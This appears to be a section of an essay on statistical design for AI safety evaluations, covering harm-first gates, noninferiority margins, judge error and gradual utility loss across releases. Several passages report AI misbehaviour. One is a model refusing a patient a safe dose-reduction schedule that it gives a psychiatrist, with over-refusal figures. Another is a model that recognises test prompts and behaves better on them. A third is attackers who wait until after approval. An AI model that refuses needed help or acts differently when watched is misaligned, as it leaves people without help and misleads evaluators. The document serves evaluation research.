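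An AI evaluation is quick to repeat, so fixing the plan in advance matters more than in a clinical trial. Potraghloo and colleagues needed 12 to 24 minutes to generate answers to 1,416 requests under each of five settings. At that speed, a team can test ten candidate versions in an afternoon and report the one that passes. If none of the ten is really less harmful, the chance of at least one false pass is about 22%, as with ten independent endpoints. The team should therefore choose one version before the final test or divide alpha among the candidates.

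Before anyone generates an answer for the final test, the plan should record:

- the exact versions of both models, with their settings and system instructions;
- the prompts, which nobody should have used to train or adjust either model;
- the judge, its instructions and the treatment of refusals, cheating and errors;
- the margin, the order, alpha, the sample size and the method of analysis.

Researchers can publish a file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, to prove later that they did not alter the file. Potraghloo and colleagues did this with the analysis script for a final set of 889 requests that they had not used in their design. Their choice of margin is less rigorous because, as they disclose, they set it for the main study after two of the models had already run. The final test is still much better evidence than an analysis with no plan.

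The criterion in *CoVeR* also changed after the pilot. In that pilot, which used 400 questions, Roh and Han required accuracy within 1 point of an agent that checks its evidence at every step. For the full study, they replaced this with formal tests and a 2-point margin, and they report the change as a new specification. Changing a criterion after a pilot is legitimate if the final data are new, but readers should know when the standard has become looser.

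Amendments can be acceptable even after researchers have seen some results. Chen and colleagues made several after seeing results from their first model, and froze each one before the runs or analysis it applied to. They list every amendment, so readers can check which tests they planned at the start.

### Testing harm and then utility

The developers run both models and get these invented results:

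| | Current model | Safer version | Better with safer version | Worse with safer version | Difference (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests complied with, of 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) | 60 | 20 | −4.0 (−5.7 to −2.3) |
| Benign tasks completed, of 1,500 | 1,170 (78%) | 1,155 (77%) | 60 | 75 | −1.0 (−2.5 to +0.5) |

The evaluators test harm first. Of the 80 requests with a changed outcome, 60 became safe and 20 became harmful. If the versions were equally harmful, a split at least this favourable would occur about 4 times in a million. The harm test succeeds, so the evaluators can go on to test utility.

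For utility, the standard error is √(135 − 15²/1,500)/1,500, or about 0.77 points, so the interval extends 1.5 points on each side of the estimate. Because utility counts successes, noninferiority depends on the lower end of the interval. That end is −2.5, which is above the margin of −3, so the safer version is noninferior. The developers can claim that it is less harmful and that its completion rate on benign tasks is at most 3 points lower.

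The utility test passed because the developers ran both models on the same tasks. If they had given each model a separate set of 1,500 tasks and found the same success rates, the interval would have run from −4.0 to +2.0 and the test would have failed. They would have needed almost four times as many tasks for each model to match the precision of the paired comparison.

### When tasks come in groups

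The calculation assumes that every task gives independent information, which is often untrue. A benchmark may contain ten questions about one document or ten bugs in one program, and a single misreading of the document will probably lead to several wrong answers.

Suppose the 1,500 benign tasks come in 150 groups of ten, and the changes in outcome have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. This correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the group size and *r* is the correlation. Here the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, from 0.77 to 1.07 points, and the interval widens to −3.1 to +1.1. The utility test now fails, even though the answers are the same as before.

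The correlation leaves the developers with the equivalent of about 790 independent tasks instead of 1,500. It also greatly reduces power if 9% of tasks change outcome, as in the example.

| True loss of utility | Power with independent tasks | Power with groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 80% |
| 1 point | 73% | 47% |

Adding groups helps much more than enlarging them. Doubling each group to 20 tasks would raise the effective number of tasks from about 790 to 1,030, while doubling the number of groups would raise it to about 1,580. To have 90% power if the true loss is 1 point, the developers would need about 450 groups of ten.

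Grouping clearly matters in *Signed but Not Safe*. Chen and colleagues compared the utility of two methods on 240 pairs of runs, which came from 48 tasks, each repeated under five conditions. Their interval accounts for this grouping and extends about 14 points on each side of the estimate. If the 240 pairs had been independent, it would have extended at most about 13 points, even if the two methods' outcomes had differed in every pair.

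An evaluation with very few groups can be inconclusive. Researchers should replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, about 2.14 for 15 groups, because they cannot estimate the variation between groups precisely. They can still state a small study's limits, as Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) do in *Stateful CARS*, which studied a way to keep tool-using AI agents within fixed rules. The paper describes its utility result as a null at pilot scale and does not present it as proof that the agent lost no utility.

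Harmful requests also come in groups because many prompt collections contain several versions of one request. In the example, a design effect of 1.9 would widen the harm interval to about −6.4 to −1.6, which would still pass the harm test.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Many AI evaluations are too large for people to score, so researchers use another AI model as the judge. The judge's mistakes make a loss of utility look smaller, even if they are random and affect both tested models equally.

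Suppose the judge correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so a measured difference is 0.8 times the true one. If the safer version reduces success from 78% to 74.5%, the true loss is 3.5 points, which exceeds the 3-point margin. The measured rates are 72.4% and 69.6%, a loss of 2.8 points, which is within the margin.

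A measured loss of 2.8 points passes only if the whole confidence interval is above −3. With 1,500 independent tasks, the unacceptable version would pass about 0.5% of the time under an accurate judge and about 3.6% of the time under the inaccurate one, which is more than the 2.5% the test is supposed to allow. A larger sample makes this worse, because the estimate settles at −2.8 as tasks are added. The version would pass half the time with about 230,000 tasks and almost every time with many more.

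The same mistakes also add noise, which makes good models more likely to fail. A version with a true loss of 1 point would pass 42% of the time instead of 73%.

If the developers know the error rates, they can correct the margin by multiplying it by 0.8 as well, which gives 2.4 measured points. They can estimate the rates by having people score a random sample of answers from both models. The estimates need to be fairly precise, because if the true multiplier is 0.7, a measured margin of 2.4 allows a real loss of about 3.4 points.

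Random mistakes are less dangerous in the example's harm test, because a true difference of zero is still zero when multiplied by 0.8. They can hide a real reduction in harm, but on average they don't create a false one. If the harm test only requires noninferiority, random mistakes make it easier to pass, as they do in the utility test.

Judging errors that affect the two models differently can produce a false result in either test. Suppose both versions give harmful answers to the same 120 of 1,000 requests, but the new version words them more politely. If the judge detects 95% of the current model's harmful answers and only 70% of the new version's, the measured rates are 11.4% and 8.4%. The new version would easily pass the harm test without being any less harmful. Hiding the models' identities from the judge helps against favouritism, but it does not prevent errors caused by the wording.

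Real judges can be wrong by more than a typical margin. The judge used by Potraghloo and colleagues measured a 6.6-point rise in harmful compliance when the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite ran fewer experts. Human reviewers, who did not know which setting had produced each answer, measured a rise of 2.5 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers and 4.7 points when they included partial ones. The 4.1-point gap between the judge and the stricter human count is larger than the study's 3-point margin, though part of it depends on whether partial answers count as harmful.

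It is better to avoid a judge when possible. Chen and colleagues used artificial tasks whose requirements a program can check exactly. Such tasks are less realistic, because few requests to a deployed model have answers that a program can check.

### Which published evaluations have a gate

Spotify's rule for testing changes to its app is a useful comparison for AI evaluations. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses A/B tests, which randomly show users the old or the new version of a product. The basic rule is to release a change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric is noninferior, meaning that it does not get worse by more than a margin. For example, when a change is meant to increase music listening, the minutes of podcasts people play can be a guardrail metric.

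In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) proposes a different rule for releasing AI models, in which utility cannot compensate for too much risk. The table compares both rules with three of the AI evaluations.

| Source | Harm | Utility | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potraghloo and colleagues | Noninferiority test, 3-point margin | Accuracy reported without a noninferiority test | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Superiority test, primary endpoint | Reported as a guardrail, mainly by intervals | None |
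| Roh and Han | Not tested | Noninferiority test, 2-point margin | None |
| Eslamimehr | Risk must be within a limit in every domain | No noninferiority test in the release rule | Safety gate on release |
| Schultzberg and colleagues | No separate harm endpoint | Guardrails must all be noninferior | All tests required, in no order |

None of them tests harm first and then makes a formal noninferiority test of utility depend on the result. The two AI studies that measure both harm and utility are close enough to this design to show what a gate would change.

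*SafeStart* is a method for undoing the harm caused by running fewer experts. It runs all the experts while the model reads the request and writes the first eight tokens (words or parts of words), then switches to fewer. On the 889 new requests, Potraghloo and colleagues compared harmful compliance with that of the original model:

| Model | Increase with fewer experts throughout | Increase with SafeStart | Noninferior at 3 points? |
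|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | No |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |

The noninferiority tests use a one-sided alpha of 0.05 rather than the stricter 0.025. A noninferiority test is the right harm test here because the method's appeal is speed, and nobody expects it to make the original model safer. In the main study, SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gain at moderate batch sizes and stayed within 1.4 points of the original model on a mathematics benchmark. A harm-first plan would have allowed a formal utility test on two of the three models and only a descriptive result for the third.

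The study also shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of a faster model. Running fewer experts raised harmful compliance by up to 18.4 points in the main comparison, while scores on a general knowledge benchmark fell by less than 2 points.

The results in *Signed but Not Safe* would easily have passed a harm gate. On the main model, Qwen3-8B, unsafe decisions under attack fell from 69.4% to 9.0% when agents passed requirements along in a signed list that a program then checked, a drop of 60.4 points (interval 51.4 to 69.4). Utility was 0.4 points lower (interval −14.2 to +13.3), and the abstract reports "no detectable utility loss".

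That phrase is accurate but easy to misread, because the data are compatible with a loss of 14 points. With any margin below 14.2, the utility test would have failed. Chen and colleagues planned one formal equivalence test on utility, comparing signed and unsigned lists with a margin of 5 points either way, and they report that it did not show equivalence. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the signed list reduced utility by 28.7 points overall compared with the unsigned structured format. The reduction in harm is convincing on both models, but whether utility falls much seems to depend on the model.

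*Operon-S1* describes a biomedical agent that hands some of its decisions to a small separate model. Hou and colleagues report, as their main finding, no measurable change in the agent's score on five of six benchmarks, but a reader needs the margin and the intervals to know how large a loss that rules out. On the sixth, every active version of the decision model lowered the score. The system also has what its developers call a promotion gate, which tests for better decisions rather than for harm. A retrained decision model enters service only if it beats its predecessor and three simple baselines.

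### A safety limit without a noninferiority test

The release rule in *SAGE* is closest in purpose to a harm-first gate. It allows a model to be released only if the evidence of risk is within a fixed limit in each of six domains, including cyberattacks and fraud. Useful behaviour cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

If a developer applies the rule by comparing only the observed rate with the limit, a model could pass a small test by luck, so comparing an upper confidence bound with the limit would be safer. The study's test of ten AI models had 30 to 47 judged responses per model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a harmful-compliance score of zero with 30 responses, some of them to benign requests. Even if all 30 requests had been harmful, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the compliance rate at about 10%.

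The AI judges were the main weakness. They scored only 375 of the 794 responses, and Eslamimehr calls the missing judgements a major limitation. In an accuracy check on 39 examples, the judges' combined scores correlated at 0.58 with the reference scores, just above the required 0.50. Judges of that quality might detect a large difference between models, but it is doubtful that they could support a 3-point margin.

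Eslamimehr's comparison of models uses a weighted average instead of the gate. Safety on harmful requests counts for 45%, helpfulness on benign ones for 25%, and redirecting users and avoiding needless refusals for the rest. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5 nano on this average (0.93 against 0.84), although its harmful-compliance score is worse (0.033 against 0.021). The differences in harm are too small to mean much with so few responses, but they illustrate the usual problem with a combined endpoint, where better helpfulness can hide more harm.

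### What Spotify's rule would add

The developers of the hypothetical model could treat lower harm as the success metric and benign task completion as the guardrail. Under Spotify's basic rule, these would act like co-primary endpoints, so each test would use the full alpha and the order of testing would not affect the release decision.

Power does need to be corrected for the number of guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the accepted chance of missing a good change by that number plus one. With one guardrail and a target of 80% overall power, each test needs 90% power. If a team planned each of ten independent guardrails for only 80% power, a harmless change would pass all of them less than 11% of the time. An AI developer who adds separate guardrails for coding, mathematics, translation and so on will soon have this problem.

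Spotify's full rule also blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse, even when the loss is within the margin. This catches small losses that a very large study can detect. The check makes sense for a company that runs many tests, because a series of small accepted losses can add up to a large one. But it would be too strict for a safety change that is expected to reduce utility slightly, because the developers have already decided that a small loss is worth accepting.

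### Choosing a setting before the final test

A developer often has many versions of a system, such as one model with a safety filter at different levels of strictness. With *Learn then Test*, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, the developer can test these versions in a fixed sequence. The null hypothesis for each version is that its risk exceeds a chosen limit. The developer starts with the version expected to be safest, moves towards less strict ones until a test fails to reject the null hypothesis, and can then choose the most useful version that passed.

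Suppose five settings of a filter, from strictest to loosest, let through 12, 21, 34, 46 and 60 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the limit is 5%. If the true rate were 5%, a count of 34 or fewer would occur about 0.9% of the time, so the third setting passes at an alpha of 0.025. A count of 46 or fewer would be common, so the fourth setting fails and testing stops. The developer can use any of the first three. With a Bonferroni correction for five settings, passing would require a p-value of 0.005, and the third setting, probably the most useful of the three, would fail.

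*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of safeguards for biology assistants, uses a Bonferroni correction for a similar choice. It compares 22 thresholds for a safeguard and selects the lowest one whose upper confidence bound is within a limit. The correction is simple and needs no assumption about which threshold is safest, but it requires more data. With a total alpha of 0.05 and no observed errors, correcting for 22 thresholds raises the upper bound from about 3/*n* to 6.1/*n*, so meeting the same limit takes about twice as many requests. The paper also warns that its bounds describe performance on a benchmark and do not guarantee the same performance with real users.

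A developer can combine *Learn then Test*, which orders the settings, with a harm-first gate, which orders the endpoints. The developer would choose a filter setting on one set of prompts, then compare that version with the current model on new prompts, testing harm first and utility second. The new prompts are necessary because the chosen setting may have looked good partly by luck.

### Trials of AI with patients

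When an AI system affects medical care, researchers can measure what happens to patients instead of scoring the system's answers. MASAI, a trial with more than 100,000 women in Sweden, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. Its primary endpoint was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include some that the readers missed. The investigators tested this endpoint for noninferiority, since much of the appeal of AI support is that radiologists have fewer images to read. The design is closer to a harm gate that requires noninferiority than to one that requires a reduction in harm.

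In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health gave some of its clinicians an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment among the clinicians who had the assistant. Fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients, so a study of this kind also needs to measure outcomes such as whether patients recovered. Visits to the same clinician are related, and an analysis that treated them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

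## Arguments for and against harm-first testing of AI systems

None of the AI studies described so far made a formal utility test depend on a harm result, so nobody can compare evaluations with a gate to similar ones without. The arguments therefore rest on reasoning and on evidence about individual parts of the design.

### The case for a gate

One argument for testing harm first is that an AI system can harm people who don't benefit from it. In a drug trial, the patients who might bleed less are the same patients who might have a heart attack, so a trade between the two can be in their interest. When an AI model helps someone commit fraud, the victim gains nothing from the model's ability to write better code. A weighted average of harm and utility lets developers offset one group's loss with another group's gain, and a harm-first gate prevents this.

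Harm-first testing rules out trading any increase in harm for greater usefulness, even when the trade would be a very good one. A version that completes far more tasks fails if its harm result is merely uncertain, and the people who would have used it lose that benefit. Passing the harm test also shows only that a version is less harmful than the one it was compared with. A model that complies with 8% of harmful requests is better than one that complies with 12%, but 8% may still be far too many.

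A test plan fixed in advance also keeps developers from picking the most flattering result afterwards. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) on up to 22 models. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models, and their rankings differed. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst score on part of R-Judge, where it recognised only 4% of harmless activity logs as harmless. A developer who chose what to report after seeing these results could advertise the first score and leave out the second.

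Honest researchers can also be misled by small samples. Wang and colleagues saw a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between these two scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

A critic can answer that the written plan prevents this, not the order of the tests. That is largely right, since two co-primary endpoints with a frozen plan give the same protection. The only protection the order adds is that developers can't fall back on a utility claim when the harm test fails. No plan stops them from choosing an easy benchmark at the start.

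Stating the margin in advance lets people criticise the accepted loss before anyone has a result to defend. But a team may treat the margin as an allowance. If the rules permit a loss of 3 points, it has little reason to work for a loss of only 1.

Finally, developers have held back useful models for safety reasons without a formal gate. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. The delay is a precedent for considering harm before utility, but not for the statistical method. A company that makes such a decision without fixing a threshold can decide the other way next time. But a few alarming transcripts can justify holding back a model even when no planned endpoint has changed, so a formal gate should not replace this kind of judgement.

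### When refusing is also harmful

A harm-first design assumes that researchers can separate harm from lost utility. In medicine, withholding information can injure someone just as wrong information can. A model that refuses more often may therefore pass the harm test while putting people in danger.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios. It scored commission harm (saying something dangerous) from 0 to 3 and omission harm (leaving out something the person needs) from 0 to 4. In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, for three years. The patient has ten days of pills left and cannot see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

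In all five scored responses to the patient, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, although it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave a schedule in all five responses.

| Model | Commission harm (0 to 3) | Omission harm (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
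| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

A harm endpoint that covered only commission would make GPT-5.2 look safest, though it has the second-highest omission score. This mismatch is mostly due to blank responses, which made up 86 of GPT-5.2's 600 responses in the main run. All but one of the blanks had used up the output limit. A blank response contains no dangerous statement, so a commission-only endpoint would count it as harmless. Without the blanks, GPT-5.2's omission score falls to 0.64, the lowest of the six.

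Gringras also cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which omissions made up 76.6% of the clinical errors. An endpoint that counted only wrong statements would have missed about three quarters of those errors.

The size of the problem is less certain than these figures suggest. Gringras chose scenarios in which safety training and medical need conflict, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 produced those in the table using a detailed checklist, and its own answers were among those it scored. It found some omission harm in 551 responses, but a second AI judge with a different scoring guide gave 477 of them a score of zero. Two doctors who used the second guide agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other.

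Much of the gap comes from the guide, under which a refusal that points the person to at least one realistic source of help can score no more than 1. It is therefore partly a matter of definition whether sending the patient to an emergency department is a harmful omission or sensible caution. Even the benchmark's reference answer treats a ten-day schedule as an incomplete stopgap.

Developers can meet most of this objection by adding a second harm test. Before anyone tested utility, the new version would have to both comply with fewer harmful requests and be noninferior on dangerous omissions, so it could not pass by refusing more. The omissions may overlap with the utility endpoint, but the fixed sequence limits false claims no matter how closely the endpoints are related. The test set should also include cases where caution is the right answer, as in six of the IatroBench scenarios, or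 it will reward recklessness. The harder problem is finding a judge that can score omissions reliably.

### When a model is safe because it is incapable

A model can do well on a harm test because it refuses harmful tasks or because it is unable to complete them. AgentHarm bases its score on how much of the task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, just as a refusal does.

Suppose the current model and a new version both attempt 20% of harmful tasks. The current model succeeds in 60% of its attempts and the new version in 40%. Harmful completions fall from 12% to 8%, so the new version easily passes the harm test, although it is no less likely to attempt a harmful task. If a later upgrade restores the 60% success rate, harmful completions will rise back to 12%.

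*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports tests of one model in six languages. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Gaikwad dropped the copyright requests from the results because they measured ability instead of safety.

A model can also score well without exercising any judgement. R-Judge asks models to label activity logs as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the logs are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe logs that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe log and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

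F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

The constant answer scores higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some extent. It would score only 0.5 if the score were the average of its accuracy on safe logs and its accuracy on unsafe logs.

Incapacity does not fully explain good safety scores. Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on AgentHarm, answered only 30% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a difficult science test. But Mixtral-8x22B did nearly as badly on GPQA (33%) and tied for the worst AgentHarm score. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores also correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure harmful compliance, but the correlation suggests that AgentHarm partly measures willingness to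 comply.

One reply is that being unable to complete harmful tasks does make a model safe, since a model that cannot write working malware does no damage with it, even if it attempts to. This holds only while the model stays incapable, and users may give it better tools or train it further. The utility test offers some protection, because a version that has become worse at everything should fail it, but the test will not detect an inability limited to one language or one kind of task. Researchers should therefore count refusals, failed attempts and completed harmful tasks separately, and say which of them accounts for the improvement.

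### What the test prompts leave out

A confidence interval applies only to prompts like those in the test. The harmful requests in a test are not a random sample of future requests, so a precise result can still predict poorly what happens after release.

Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automated judge labelled none of the 75 answers to the English requests unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers to the translations (9.3%). From the English results alone, a tester would put the upper limit on the unsafe rate at about 5%, but the observed rate in each of the other languages was higher, from 6.7% to 10.7%.

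The experiment covers one model, and no native speaker checked the labels or translations, so errors may explain some of the difference. It still shows how a valid result for one group of prompts can mislead people about another. Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In a 2020 study, the oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

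Medical trials have the same weakness, since their patients are not a random sample of later patients either. Researchers still learn which treatment did better among the people they studied. The analogy fails for people who want to misuse a model because, unlike heart disease, they can adapt to the test by looking for requests the developers did not try. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that passing a test before release cannot limit harm afterwards if an attacker can stay inactive until approval and then strike.

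The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a new version complies with 12% of harmful requests in real use, the same as the current model. If it recognises a third of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of those, its measured rate falls to 8%. A larger sample does not correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of 8% more precise.

Developers can reduce these problems by using fresh prompts that resemble real traffic, including some written by people from other countries and professions. They can also fix gaps that users report after release. Gaikwad accepts that this works to a degree, but points out that the main incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they may miss harms elsewhere. Treating approval as provisional is a more important safeguard. If developers keep measuring harm after release and can withdraw a model quickly, a misleading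 test does damage for a shorter time.

### Severe harms

The harms that worry people most may never occur in a test. Suppose the current model gives dangerous help in 1 of every 100,000 harmful requests, and a new version halves that rate. By the formula used for hazard ratios, researchers need about 88 dangerous answers across both models to have 90% power to detect the improvement. To get that many, they would have to send nearly 6 million harmful requests to each model.

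Generating the answers might be feasible. At the speed at which Potraghloo and colleagues ran their small models, 6 million requests would take roughly five to ten weeks per model. Scoring the answers is much harder. A judge that wrongly flags only 1 harmless answer in 1,000 would raise almost 6,000 false alarms per model. People would have to separate these from the dangerous answers, about 59 from the current model and 29 from the new one. Even if they found no dangerous answers in *n* requests, the rule of three would still leave a possible rate of about 3/*n*.

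Testers can raise the event rate by testing the most dangerous requests with the strongest jailbreaks they know. They can also count a more common warning sign, such as a partly correct plan for an attack, but they then need evidence that fewer warning signs mean fewer disasters. The AUSTRI trial had a similar limitation, since it measured hospital admissions and provided little evidence about deaths.

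A harm-first test is suited to harms that occur often enough for their rates to be compared. Critics can reasonably object that comparing rates is the wrong test for catastrophic harms. For those, developers need to know whether the model can provide the dangerous help at all, and whether their other safeguards would stop someone from using it. A good result on ordinary harmful requests should not excuse developers from either check.

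### How small losses add up

Developers release new models often and usually compare each version with the one before it. If ten successive versions each lose 1 point of utility, all ten can pass a test with a 3-point margin, even though utility falls by 10 points in total. Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. In drug development, it can happen when each new drug only has to be noninferior to the previous one.

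Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated bio-creep in software that detects disease in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). At the time, the FDA approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed updates separately, but it had proposed letting manufacturers make updates under a plan agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues studied which rule to use for accepting updates automatically.

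Their endpoints were sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one endpoint and worsened neither by more than 5 percentage points. They compared several rules:

- never update the software;
- test each update against the most recently approved version;
- test each update against the original version;
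- test each update against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure.

Testing against every approved version is a serial gate. Feng and colleagues also gave this rule an error allowance, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time steps. Each new test uses part of the allowance, and that part is freed when the test leaves the window.

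The simulations used three patterns of updates to show where each rule fails. In the slow-decline pattern, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one endpoint and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse endpoint alternating from one update to the next. Each update was an acceptable trade, but every two consecutive updates left the software 1.25 points worse on both endpoints. In the mixed pattern, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. In the rapid-improvement pattern, each proposal was 4 points better on both endpoints than the version in use.

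| Comparison for each update | Slow decline: final specificity | Mixed pattern: final specificity | Rapid improvement: average specificity during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (never update) | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Original version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Under the slow decline, testing against the latest version allowed an average of about nine updates. The software lost 6.8 points of specificity and 7.3 points of sensitivity, more than the margin for a single update. Testing against the original nearly prevented this, but it did badly under the mixed pattern. Once the software had improved a lot, a proposed update could lose much of that gain and still beat the original.

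Testing against every approved version did reasonably well in all three cases, but it was slower to approve better versions. Under rapid improvement, it ended at about 80% specificity, as did all the other rules that allowed updates. A more flexible variant, which allowed more risk after each clear improvement, gave almost the same results. A gate holds back performance the most when updates are reliably good. When the updates came from retraining one model on more and more data, approving everything worked best, with an average specificity of 92.8% against 85.8% for the cautious rule.

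These are simulations, with 50 runs of each, and most assume the patient population stays the same. When changing conditions repeatedly altered which version was better, the cautious rule failed, ending at 63.2% specificity, while the original software would have had 77.2%. Feng and colleagues conclude that no rule they studied could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the possible improvement. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic rule handle updates in between.

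An AI developer could adapt the idea by testing each new model against both the current model and a fixed older one. The margin might be 3 points against the current model and 5 points against the older one. If this rule had applied to the ten versions that each lost 1 point, later versions would have started to fail after about four releases, when the total loss neared 5 points.

The test data also need to be new. Feng and colleagues assumed that each update was tested on patient data collected after its submission, whereas AI developers can reuse a benchmark for years. In the earlier example with 1,500 benign tasks, the standard error was 0.77 points. If developers try ten equally useful versions on the same tasks and keep the best scorer, chance will inflate its score by up to about 1.2 points on average. Repeating this with every release can hide a steady decline.

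### Errors or costs

A more basic objection is that limiting false claims may be the wrong aim. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a good decision depends on how bad each mistake would be.

In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) urged the FDA to choose a testing procedure by starting from the decision it has to make. They pointed out that across everything the agency decides, the chance of at least one false positive is close to 100%. Yet nobody thinks the agency should correct for all those tests together, because it would then approve almost nothing. So the number of tests alone cannot determine how strict each one should be.

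They apply this to trials in which both endpoints must succeed. If the drug affects neither endpoint and the tests are independent, the chance that both succeed at an alpha of 0.025 is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. Each test could use an alpha of √0.025, or about 0.158, and the chance of a mistaken approval would still be 2.5%.

This would be a bad rule for harm and utility, because developers would almost 15.8% of the time approve a much less harmful model that loses the full utility margin. Niehaus and colleagues note that the adjustment would not suit every case. But their general point still holds, because a developer should know what decision each test supports before choosing its alpha.

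Conventional significance thresholds imply a judgement about how much a false positive matters relative to a false negative. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) cites a calculation that, in one standard decision model, a test at 5% makes sense only if a false positive matters 102 times as much as a false negative. At 1%, the ratio is 970. A one-sided alpha of 0.025 lies between these two thresholds.

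For a new drug, such caution can make sense because the usual treatment remains available. In a harm-first AI test, the default is to keep the current model, which may be the more harmful one. If the new version is safer but the test fails to detect this, people continue to suffer harm that the new version would have prevented. A critic can fairly question counting that mistake as a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary replacement.

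Viviano and colleagues explain strict testing by incentives instead. Suppose a researcher runs *J* tests at level *p* and earns *b* for each success. If none of the treatments work, the expected reward is *J* × *p* × *b*. To make the study unprofitable in that case, the regulator can set this equal to the study's cost, *C*:

*p* = *C* / (*b* × *J*).

If the cost stays the same however many treatments the researcher tests, doubling their number halves *p*, as in the Bonferroni correction. If the cost doubles too, *p* does not change and no correction is needed. A calculation based on published costs of clinical trials lowers a 5% threshold for one test to 3.2% for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three, compared with 2.5% and 1.7% under Bonferroni.

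The economic model covers several treatments or groups of patients, not several outcomes, so it gives no rule for dividing alpha between harm and utility. But it is relevant to developers who test many candidate AI models. Once they have the prompts and a judge, testing another candidate costs very little. Their costs are almost fixed, and under the economic model that calls for something close to a full correction for multiple testing. The economic argument therefore supports strict error control where developers can cheaply keep trying and have a reason to do so. It is much weaker for an internal decision that nobody will advertise.

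### Four rules for one decision

The harm-first rule can matter a lot, for example if a new version of an AI system is slightly less harmful than the current one and much more useful.

| | Current model | New version | Better with new version | Worse with new version | Difference (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests complied with, of 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 112 (11.2%) | 34 | 26 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
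| Benign tasks completed, of 1,500 | 1,170 (78%) | 1,290 (86%) | 180 | 60 | +8.0 (+6.0 to +10.0) |

The harm interval includes zero, so the harm test fails. Under a strict gate, the developers then cannot make a formal claim about utility, even though the improvement is about eight standard errors from zero, and they keep the current model. The harm test may have failed only because the sample was too small, since they would need about 9,800 harmful requests to have 90% power to detect a true reduction of 0.8 points.

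**Both endpoints required.** The result is the same, because the harm test has failed.

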